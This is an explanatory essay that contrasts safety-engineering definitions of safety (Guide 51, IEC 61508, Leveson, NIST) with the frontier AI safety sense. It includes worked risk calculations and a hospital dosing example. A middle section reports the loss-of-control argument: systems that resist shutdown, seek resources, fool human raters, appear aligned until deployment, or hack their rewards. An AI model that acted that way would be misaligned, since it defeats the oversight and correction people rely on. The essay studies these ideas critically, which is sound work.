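# What "safety" means in trustworthy AI lists and in frontier AI safety

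## What safety and security meant in engineering before AI

People who write about AI policy use "safety" in two main ways. Governments publish lists of the properties that a trustworthy AI system should have, called trustworthiness characteristics, and "safe" is usually one of them. In this list sense, safety has an engineering meaning, close to the wording of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): a deployed system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. Researchers, companies and officials who work on the most capable models mostly use "safety" in the frontier sense, to mean preventing catastrophic harm from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

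Suppose two officials call the same language model safe. One works for a health regulator and has watched a hospital use the model to draft discharge letters, which a doctor checks before they go out. She means that this use does not put patients at unacceptable risk. The other tests new models for a government institute. He means that his team could not get serious help from the model with making a biological weapon and saw no sign of it resisting shutdown. Neither has checked what the other checked, so the model could invent drug doses and still pass his tests, or write faultless letters and still help a terrorist. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, found no clear consensus, in practice or in academic work, on what makes an AI system safe.

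The health official's sense of "safety" comes from safety engineering, which had a fairly exact vocabulary long before anyone applied it to language models.

### Harm, hazard and tolerable risk

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define the basic terms in *Safety aspects* (2014), or Guide 51, a guide for committees that draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade or a tank of chlorine. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A blade in a locked room is the same hazard as a blade on an open workbench, but it carries less risk because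 hardly anyone goes near it.

Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". To make a product safe, a manufacturer therefore only has to reduce risk to a tolerable level, meaning the level people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. ISO/IEC list considerations for setting that level, including cost-effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. Committees should also review this level under the guide when new technology or knowledge makes a lower risk affordable. A product can thus become unsafe without changing. For example, a car without seat belts was ordinary in 1950 but would be unsafe today.

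Engineers can estimate a risk, but they cannot decide alone whether it is tolerable. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call such questions "trans-scientific", Alvin Weinberg's term, because they involve moral and political judgment as well as facts. Habli (2024) applies this point to AI in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*. He argues that the people a system affects, or representatives such as regulators, must help decide what risk is acceptable, and that anyone judging a risk must ask "unacceptable to whom".

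ISO and IEC advise drafters to replace the word "safe" wherever possible with a description of the objective, for example "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". They say the public often misunderstands "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. Under this guidance, neither official could have called the model safe without naming the harm in question.

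Guide 51 also holds designers responsible for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". In defining the term, ISO/IEC mention users who are children, elderly people and people with disabilities. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so a chair should bear a standing adult. A warning in the manual is not enough. ISO/IEC put a design that removes the hazard or reduces the risk first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, since guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. In AI policy, "misuse" usually means harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, and people who read both literatures can easily miss the difference.

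### Safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has spent much of her career arguing that a machine made of dependable parts is not necessarily safe. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that consistently makes its product while leaking toxins into the neighborhood is reliable but unsafe.

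Her clearest case is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As it descended, its landing legs unfolded and produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. The onboard software treated these signals as touchdown, as its engineers had been told to interpret them, and shut off the descent engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs had worked and the software had met its specification, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. The designers had not foreseen how the two would interact.

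People and organizations are part of the system too. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 passengers and crew. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The first officer, under pressure to keep to the schedule, had gone back to the wheelhouse before the ship cast off, which was common practice. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light. The car deck had been designed without dividers so that vehicles could drive on and off easily, and the water ran freely across it. A sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely. The officials, designers and crew had each made decisions that were reasonable given the information they had. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the system and that people have to control it at that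 level.

Leveson counts any unplanned and unacceptable loss as an accident, including a lost mission or lost money, so her notion of safety is wider than the one in Guide 51. The IEC limits its account of functional safety to physical injury and damage to health but, like Leveson, holds that nobody can determine safety without considering the whole system and its environment.

### A worked example

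Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC (2004) gives the example of a sensor that cuts the power to an electric motor before the motor overheats. Heat-resistant insulation on the same motor is not functional safety, though it may protect against the same hazard. The general standard for functional safety is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), known as IEC 61508. Engineers apply it to systems such as railway signalling and emergency shutdown in chemical plants. For each protective function, they must specify what it does and how likely it must be to work.

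In a hypothetical chemical plant, a pressure vessel has a device that closes the feed valve when the pressure passes a set limit. The pressure passes the limit once in ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year, and engineers call each such occasion a demand. If the device did nothing, every demand would burst the vessel. The parties concerned will tolerate 0.00005 bursts a year, or one in 20,000 years. How often may the device fail?

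Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, an engineer at the UK's Health and Safety Executive, derives the answer. The risk without the device is the frequency of the dangerous event multiplied by its consequence. The tolerable risk is the tolerable frequency multiplied by the same consequence, because the device makes bursts rarer without making them milder. When one divides the tolerable risk by the unprotected risk, the consequence cancels out:

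permitted probability of failure on demand = tolerable frequency ÷ demand frequency

0.00005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0005

The device may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, each corresponding to a band of failure probabilities. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) gives the following bands from the 2010 edition for functions that face no more than about one demand a year.

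| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to just under 1 in 10,000 |

The device needs level 3. An engineer can work this out only with a defined use, a known hazard and an agreed tolerable level of risk. The demand rate of 0.1 is specific to this vessel in this plant, with these operators. In a plant where the pressure passes the limit once in fifty years, the same arithmetic gives 1 failure in 400 demands and level 2. This is one reason why, as Fowler stresses, a safety integrity level belongs to a function that someone needs performed in a particular setting, not to a system or a component.

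The hazard has to be known because the calculation covers only one event, which someone has to have thought to analyze. It leaves out, for example, the risk that the vessel leaks poison at normal pressure. A low failure rate also doesn't help if the specification is wrong, say because the limit is set too high. Leveson goes further and calls attempts to extend probabilistic risk assessment to software disappointing, because the method analyzes failures and much software causes accidents while doing what its specification requires. IEC's own list of the causes of dangerous failure begins with incorrect specifications.

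The tolerable frequency has to come from outside the calculation, and one way to get it is to start from a tolerable risk of death. In an exercise in The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *Answers to Examples*, the tolerable risk of a fatality is 0.00001 a year and one accident in ten kills someone, which allows 0.0001 accidents a year. If one burst in five were fatal, the same tolerable risk would give the 0.00005 in the example above. If the tolerable frequency were a tenth of that, the device would need level 4. Somebody must still choose the tolerable risk. IEC 61508 contains no specific figure for it, and Brown lists where engineers look instead, including regulators' guidelines, the law, industry standards and agreements between the parties.

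### Security

In everyday engineering use, security means protection against deliberate attack or unauthorized action. According to Habli, engineers distinguish safety from security by intent, treating unintended harm as a safety accident or incident and malicious harm as a security event. The arithmetic above doesn't work for attacks, because someone who wants the vessel to burst does not act at random once in ten years and will probably disable the device first. IEC therefore left precautions against unauthorized persons out of IEC 61508. In the third edition, on which voting closed in November 2026, IEC (2026) asks engineers to consider security when they analyze hazards and risks, but otherwise sets no requirements for malevolent action and refers them to separate security standards.

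Computer scientists often use a more formal notion of security, which *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) summarizes. A security policy divides a system's possible states into allowed and forbidden ones. A breach occurs when the system enters a forbidden state, and a security mechanism is anything that enforces the policy, such as a password check. On this view, a system is secure relative to rules that somebody wrote, and those rules may be bad. Singhal gives the example of a gun in a safe that only its owner can open. The gun is secure because nobody unauthorized can use it, but the lock does not limit what the owner does with it. Officials who speak of national security mean something broader, closer to the political scientist Arnold Wolfers's definition of security as the absence of threats to acquired values.

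English has separate words for safety and security, but German and Chinese can use one word for both. In German, functional safety is *funktionale Sicherheit*, as in the title of the IEC standard, and information security is *Informationssicherheit*. Chinese uses *anquan* in the terms for food safety (*shipin anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). A translator who finds either word in a document about AI has to work out from context whether the writer meant safety, security or both.

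### Models, systems and frontier AI

An AI model is the trained component that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is the model together with its software, users, setting and procedures. In the hospital, the system includes the program that feeds patient records to the model, the doctor who checks each letter, and the rule that no letter is sent unchecked. Habli would also include the hospital's politics, such as whether managers rely on the technology to make up for a staff shortage. The health official was judging the system, while her colleague at the testing institute was judging mainly the model, which in Leveson's terms is a component.

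Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The UK government's definition, which Habli quotes, covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". As newer models become more capable, a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

The older method works poorly for these models. Habli considers an analysis by hazards feasible, though difficult, for an AI system with one task, such as reading traffic signs. An engineer can write down "misreads a slow-down sign in fog" and try to estimate how often it will happen. Developers of general-purpose models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose, because they are selling something that customers can use for almost anything. A hospital that adopts such a model can supply the missing context, but it often has no access to the model's inner workings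 or to its training and test data, so it cannot accurately estimate how likely the model is to cause harm.

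## How "AI safety" became the name of a research field, to 2023

The frontier sense of safety grew out of worries about machines that outpace the people who run them. These worries predate the phrase "AI safety" and at first had little to do with safety engineering. The mathematician Norbert Wiener knew of checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a similar program in charge of launching weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games because they could not train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win under those rules while destroying the country. Wiener also worried about speed. A factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible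 could bankrupt its owner before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Both machines would be doing what their specifications required, as the software on the Mars Polar Lander did.

The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of a runaway process. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Good thought the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge raised the possibility of human extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge on or beyond the "visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues find Rees's skepticism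 reasonable because nobody yet had a formal framework or observations to support such claims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Yudkowsky used the term "Friendly AI" rather than "AI safety". Both men reasoned about advanced AI as a rational agent that acts to get as much as possible of whatever it values. This assumption let them turn the old worry into an argument.

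### The argument for loss of control

The argument begins with how hard it is to state a goal. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system ordered to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. A more careful order, to make one million paperclips and then shut down, also fails. The system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps counting and takes over more and more of the planet to count better.

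More intelligence would not correct the goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A system could therefore understand that its makers wanted something else and still carry on making paperclips.

Some intermediate steps help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom calls a general version of this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. A system built to make paperclips would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even without malice or fear of death, because it could make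 no paperclips once it was off.

Designers cannot easily solve this by making the system value being switched off. Burden and colleagues summarize a result by Nate Soares and coauthors about a system with a shutdown button. If the designers assign too little value to a shutdown, the system resists it, and if they assign too much, the system tries to make people press the button. If they make the system indifferent, it takes large risks and forces a shutdown whenever a risk goes badly. For example, if steady work and a shutdown are each worth 10 points, a gamble with an even chance of 20 points or nothing is also worth 10 points on average. But if the system can provoke a shutdown whenever it loses, it gets 10 points instead of nothing, and the average rises to 15.

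The argument's biggest difference from functional safety is that the hazard is a machine with a reason to defeat the protective device, much like an attacker in security engineering.

After deep learning took off in 2012, developers came to shape a model's behavior largely through training and feedback instead of writing its goal down. If they reward an assistant for answers that people approve of, a sufficiently capable one can score higher by fooling people or by taking over the process that records their approval. Researchers call this the outer alignment problem. In the inner alignment problem, developers reward the right thing, but training produces a system that only appears to share their objective and pursues a different one once they deploy it.

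Critics have disputed most steps of the argument. Ben Garfinkel, whom Burden and colleagues discuss, compares it to reasoning about airplane windows. Most combinations of open and closed windows leave at least one open, but airplanes fly with all of them closed because designers choose that combination. Developers who saw a moderately capable system grabbing resources could likewise design the next one differently. Garfinkel also points out that understanding what people mean is part of being capable, so a highly capable system that badly misreads its instructions is less likely than the paperclip story suggests. Others have doubted that AI will progress in sudden leaps, or that advanced AI will be a single general agent instead of many limited services.

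Burden and colleagues accept some of this but still consider the argument plausible. They expect economic competition to favor general, goal-directed systems, and they think a catastrophe could also follow from gradual progress. Garfinkel's reply works only if developers see and correct dangerous behavior before systems become good at hiding it.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide audience, and funding and researchers followed. David Krueger, an AI researcher and long-time member of the community concerned about extinction, recalls in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that people adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an effort to make the concern respectable by broadening it to include problems such as self-driving car crashes.

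Krueger's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper gave a different reason for its approach, arguing that talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative and imprecise, and that researchers could study accidents more productively through practical problems in existing machine learning. Both explanations could be true, though Krueger's is one participant's reading of other people's motives.

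"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They list five problems and illustrate each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is faster |
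| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward without doing what the designer wanted | Disables its vision so that it finds no messes |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the real objective costs too much to do often | Throws out somebody's cellphone along with the candy wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The system does damage while trying things out | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The setting differs from the one used in training | Uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office |

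These problems are hard to fix. Designers could penalize the robot for changing its surroundings, but if they measure change from the starting state, the robot will also resist changes made by people or nature. They could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can itself cause harm, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Reward hacking is also hard to prevent. If a designer notices that a robot that cleans well uses a lot of bleach, and rewards it for using bleach, the robot can earn the reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

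A cleaning robot that pours away bleach because its reward depends on how much it uses is a small-scale version of the paperclip problem. Amodei and colleagues also note that an agent may have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who supplies its reward. They thus kept much of the reasoning behind the loss-of-control argument but left out superintelligence.

A safety engineer would still recognize the examples, which involve broken property, dangerous cleaning materials and flawed specifications. The paper also leaves out much of what the frontier sense of "safety" now covers. Amodei and colleagues list security and abuse as related but separate topics. They use "security" for attacks on an AI system, such as fooling a face recognition program, and "abuse" for attacks that use one, such as training a program to break into websites. Abuse in this sense is misuse, which the frontier sense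 now includes.

The five problems are not a safety analysis of the kind that IEC 61508 requires. Amodei and colleagues did not define conditions of use or a tolerable level of risk, because they wanted to find methods that would carry over from one task to another. They said that such methods would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each deployed system might fail.

### From accidents to catastrophes

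Within five years, some researchers were using the same list to describe a different field. *Concrete Problems* presents its five problems as practical issues in modern machine learning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) repeats all five, along with the example of the robot and the vase, but introduces AI safety as a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence.

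Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) to update the 2016 agenda. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both papers. The 2021 paper defines safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare but extreme events. The paper's examples include the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to one another and briefly erased a trillion dollars in stock value.

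Hendrycks and colleagues divide the field into four areas:

- Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events.
- Monitoring includes detecting malicious use and finding abilities that a model's developers did not know about.
- Alignment means giving systems objectives that reflect human values, which are hard to specify.
- Systemic safety deals with the setting in which people use AI, including cyberattacks and poor decisions by institutions.

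The 2021 agenda included misuse, which the 2016 paper had set aside, as part of safety. It also included the unexpected abilities of large models, such as GPT-3, which had learned some arithmetic without explicit training. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise describes the 2021 agenda as wider than the 2016 paper, because it includes questions about monitoring and systemic effects.

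The harms in question also grew larger. An appendix grades twelve research problems by importance. The lowest grade is for work that reduces the risk of catastrophes, and the two higher grades are for work that directly reduces the risk of permanent catastrophes. All twelve received one of the higher grades. Under Guide 51, a cut finger would also count as harm, but the appendix has no grade for work that prevents such small injuries.

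Hendrycks and colleagues draw on safety engineering. They discuss nuclear power plants and the Boeing 737 MAX, and they distinguish hazard from risk much as Guide 51 does. But they argue that existing engineering methods are not enough, because nobody writes the rules that a machine learning model follows. Training produces these rules in a form that people cannot easily read, divide into parts or repair with a short patch.

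### Alignment and existential safety

The breadth of the name "AI safety" was a problem for the people who had wanted it, because a researcher could work on the safety of self-driving cars, for example, without thinking about extinction. Krueger gives the example of Yarin Gal, a fellow research director at the UK government's AI institute, who called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. According to Krueger, people in the field popularized "AI existential safety" to counter this dilution. Burden and colleagues define existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks whose moral significance is at least comparable to that of human extinction.

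Some people instead distinguished "short-term" from "long-term" safety. Krueger objects that this distinction grouped research on fairness and transparency with work on preventing car crashes, two almost entirely separate fields, and that it implied the existential risk was far off.

"Alignment" came into use around the same time, for the narrower problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals that conflict with those of its creators or of humanity. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" and was more specific to existential risk.

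The two narrower names, "alignment" and "existential safety", have different meanings. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular person, institution or larger group. By that definition, a system that faithfully helps a terrorist build a weapon is aligned with the terrorist, but it may threaten everyone else, and existential safety covers such misuse. Conversely, a robot that breaks its owner's vases is misaligned with the owner but endangers nobody's survival.

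Usage has kept shifting. Krueger writes that a researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and adds that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. He says "AI safety" has again become shorthand for existential safety, although people also use it for a broader set of concerns.

### What 383 papers were about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested whether AI safety research is mainly about preventing extinction by reviewing papers published up to November 1, 2023. They searched two databases, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords included a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". This search found 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by looking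 for work related to 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, did not present safe AI as a clear need, or applied only to one narrow domain.

They sorted the risks into eight types. Some papers count under more than one, so the figures below add up to 475.

| Type of risk | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier performs badly on corrupted data | 110 |
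| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its outputs | 72 |
| System misspecification | Developers get the requirements wrong | 66 |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from human preferences | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks a safety limit while learning | 54 |
| Adversarial attack | Someone alters an input to fool a model | 49 |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions change after training | 47 |
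| Undesirable behavior | An agent tampers with its reward or resists correction | 20 |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last group, which is 4% of the total. Work on misaligned goals also appears under control enforcement. Even if every paper in both groups were about loss of control, such papers would make up only 16% of the total.

The methods were mostly practical. In the largest category, 115 papers developed and tested algorithms, for example to make classifiers resist noise. Another 86 trained simulated agents. Only 15 papers were purely philosophical, and only 7 tested systems in the real world. About two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce risk, according to *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025).

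Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that their findings challenge the belief that AI safety is primarily about existential risk. The evidence is strong for peer-reviewed research, but the result depends partly on the search terms. The review could include a paper that used the word "robust" but never "safety", and the largest group of papers concerns classifiers that go wrong on messy data. Leveson, who distinguishes reliability from safety, would call much of that work reliability. The review also doesn't measure what people in the field mean by "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) finds that the field's researchers and organizations tend to describe their goal in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems.

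A larger limit is that the review excludes most work outside peer review. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints, where AI safety research often first appears, and all discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites central to parts of the field. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk appears in these places, so it probably makes up a larger share of the whole field than of the 383 papers, though the difference cannot be estimated from the review.

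## How government lists defined safe AI, 2019 to 2023

While researchers were refocusing the AI safety agenda on catastrophes, governments were listing the properties that make an AI system trustworthy. Of five such lists published between 2019 and 2023, four put safety under one heading with security, robustness or both, and explained it in a sentence or two. The fifth, from NIST, gave safety its own heading and a definition taken from engineering standards.

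### Safety as part of a group

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The second of its seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety", which the group divided into four parts: resilience to attack; a fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; and reliability. General safety means that a system does what it is supposed to do "without harming living beings or the environment". Under a fallback plan, a system might respond to a problem by switching from a statistical method to fixed rules, or by asking a human operator before continuing.

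The experts wanted developers to minimize unintentional harm and prevent "unacceptable harm". That phrase is close to Guide 51's idea of tolerable risk, but the experts didn't settle who decides what is acceptable. They put the power to override a system under a different requirement, human oversight, and discussed longer-term concerns about AI separately from the seven requirements.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles a month later. Under its principle on "robustness, security and safety", AI systems should work appropriately and pose no "unreasonable safety risk" throughout their lifecycle, in "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". An engineer would probably take foreseeable misuse to mean a predictable mistake, like standing on a chair. The phrase can also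 cover deliberate harm, because some people will predictably ask a chatbot how to make a poison.

In May 2024, the OECD revised this principle to refer to unreasonable "safety and/or security risks" and to call for ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The EU experts had treated this kind of control as oversight, but the OECD made it part of safety.

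In December 2020 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set nine principles for federal agencies that use AI for purposes other than national security and defense. One is that AI should be "safe, secure, and resilient", with systematic vulnerabilities, adversarial manipulation and other malicious exploitation given as examples of threats. This principle doesn't explain how agencies should judge a system that hurts people when nobody has attacked it. A separate principle, on monitoring, tells agencies to keep ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications that depart from their intended use.

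The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* came out in March 2023, two months after the NIST framework. Under the first of its five principles, "safety, security and robustness", AI systems should function in a "robust, secure and safe way" throughout their life cycle, and organizations should keep identifying, assessing and managing the risks. The government left existing regulators to apply the principle and expected safety to be central for some and marginal for others. It did not set a common level of acceptable risk, which makes some sense if one regulator oversees medical devices and another oversees bank loans.

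### The NIST definition, clause by clause

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on January 26, 2023, at the direction of Congress. The framework is voluntary and covers organizations of any size in any sector. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is safety, which means that a system does not, "under defined conditions, lead to a state" that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The other six concern reliability, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

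NIST took this wording from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a general vocabulary for information technology known as TS 5723. TS 5723 defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way" and names safety as one of its characteristics. ISO/IEC had adapted the safety definition from a 2017 standard on software engineering. SEBoK's *Safety (glossary)* (2025), part of an online reference work for systems engineers, traces nearly the same sentence to a 1998 standard on integrity levels for systems and software. The wording NIST applied to AI was therefore about 25 years old and predated general-purpose language models.

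The older versions define safety as the "expectation" that a system will not lead to a dangerous state. In 2022 ISO/IEC changed this to a "property" of the system, so a system can be unsafe even when people expect it to be safe. NASA's engineers presumably expected the Mars Polar Lander to land safely, so it might have counted as safe under the old wording until it crashed, but under the new wording it was unsafe from the day its software was finished.

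The words "under defined conditions" mean that somebody has to write down where, how and by whom the system will be used. The definition does not specify who does this or how narrow the conditions may be. A developer could define them as adult patients, accurate records and a pharmacist who checks every prescription, and then call a tool safe even though it would recommend a fatal dose for a child. Other parts of the framework make this harder by asking organizations to document a system's intended purposes, users and settings, and to anticipate the risks of unintended uses (NIST, 2023). The OECD put a similar safeguard into the principle itself by naming foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions.

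A system can violate the definition without injuring anyone, because it only has to "lead to a state" of danger. Nobody was hurt when the sister ship of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed with its doors open, but an engineer who counts only injuries would have missed the danger. The phrase also covers harm that happens through other people's actions. A program that only prints a number can lead to a dangerous state if a nurse acts on it.

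NIST's definition of safety covers danger to human life, health, property and the environment, which are nearly the same harms as in Guide 51. It leaves out liberty, privacy, reputation and equal treatment. If a face recognition program leads the police to arrest the wrong man, he may lose his job and spend a week in jail without any danger to his life, health or property. NIST treats such harms as serious but deals with them outside its definition of safety. The definition also doesn't mention scale, so it applies whether a system endangers one patient or a million.

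"Endangered" is the weakest word in the definition NIST adopted because it has no threshold. Read literally, the definition would count every car as unsafe, since ordinary driving puts people in some danger. Guide 51 avoids this problem by defining a product as safe when the remaining risk is tolerable.

Elsewhere, NIST lists as an outcome for organizations that a system has been shown to be safe, that its "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance", and that it can fail safely, particularly beyond the limits of its knowledge. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organization has taken precautions. Combined with NIST's definition of safety, this passage comes close to the definition in Guide 51.

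The two tests still differ over whose tolerance counts. Guide 51 refers to the current values of society. In NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), risk tolerance is the readiness of an organization or other participant to bear a risk "in order to achieve its objectives". A hospital's objectives may include saving money, while the patient bears most of the risk. NIST acknowledges that laws and social norms influence tolerance, and it tells organizations to follow existing rules. But where no established guidelines exist, it says organizations should define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The answer to Habli's question, "unacceptable to whom", therefore differs between the framework and Guide 51, at least in new areas that regulators have not yet addressed.

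### Practical advice

NIST's advice on AI safety resembles industrial safety practice. NIST recommends that organizations start thinking about safety during planning and design, test the system rigorously in simulation and in the domain where people will use it, and monitor it in real time. They should be able to shut the system down, modify it or have a person step in when it departs from what they intended or expected. NIST also advises them to draw on safety work in transportation and healthcare, and to give the most urgent attention to risks of serious injury or death.

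NIST also recommends clear information for the organizations that deploy a system, responsible decisions by those organizations and their users, and documentation of risks based on evidence from real incidents. Guide 51 ranks safe design first and information for users last, but NIST does not rank its measures, so someone reading only its list could conclude that a clear manual is as good as a safer design.

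In-domain testing is easier for a product with one use than for a general-purpose model. A company that sells a program for reading chest X-rays can test it on X-rays from several hospitals. A general-purpose model has no single domain to test it in, because customers use it in different domains and many of them will have thought of uses that the company did not.

NIST's advice about shutdown comes closest to the frontier sense of safety. ISO/IEC define a person's ability to intervene as a separate characteristic, "controllability". NIST does not list controllability separately and includes the idea under safety. But its section on safety treats shutdown as an ordinary engineering precaution and does not consider a system that resists being shut down.

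### A tool that recommends drug doses

Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads a patient's age, weight, kidney function and other medicines, and recommends a dose. A doctor approves the dose and a pharmacist checks it. The program makes 200,000 recommendations a year, and 1 in 10,000 is dangerously wrong, which comes to 20 a year. The staff catch 19 of them, so one patient a year receives a dangerous dose.

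Taken literally, the definition makes this system unsafe, because it endangers somebody's health every year. A tolerable-risk test needs more information. If patients at the hospital received four dangerous doses a year before the hospital bought the program, and the regulator will tolerate two, the system passes. NIST recommends some comparison of this kind with human performance, but notes that this is hard to do systematically because AI systems perform tasks differently from people.

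If the staff get used to the program being right and catch only 16 of the 20 errors, four patients a year receive dangerous doses. The system then fails the test, even though nobody has changed its code. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings.

The count depends on what is included in the system. The software alone leads to 20 dangerous states a year, because a wrong dose on the screen endangers a patient until somebody notices it. A system that includes the doctor and the pharmacist leads to only one. NIST describes all its characteristics as attributes of a "socio-technical system", which supports the second count. A vendor would presumably prefer that count, since it credits the program with the pharmacist's work.

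The same program can fail in many other ways, and NIST's list puts them under different headings.

| What happens | Main heading in the NIST list | Is health in danger? |
|---|---|---|
| The program recommends ten times the right dose for a small child | Safe | Yes |
| It gives slightly different doses for the same record, all of them harmless | Valid and reliable | No |
| An intruder corrupts the data that trains it | Secure and resilient | Yes, if the doses become wrong |
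| A clerk can infer from its output that a patient has HIV | Privacy-enhanced | Usually not |
| It recommends too little pain relief for one ethnic group | Fair | Yes |
| Nobody can tell why it chose a dose | Explainable and interpretable | Only if this hides an error |

Three of the six cases can endanger patients but are listed under headings other than "safe". Unfairness leaves some patients with too little pain relief, which also harms their health. The intruder's attack is a security failure that leads to a safety failure. NIST accepts that the characteristics influence one another and that the weakest limits the trustworthiness of the whole, but it asks for separate evaluations of reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. If different teams at the hospital run these evaluations, the safety team could easily leave the problem of underdosed patients to the fairness team.

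NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics, but Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety still applies. A program that follows an outdated dosing table perfectly does exactly what is required of it and can still poison people. It counts as invalid under NIST's definition only if its written requirement is "recommend doses that are safe for this patient" instead of "follow the table".

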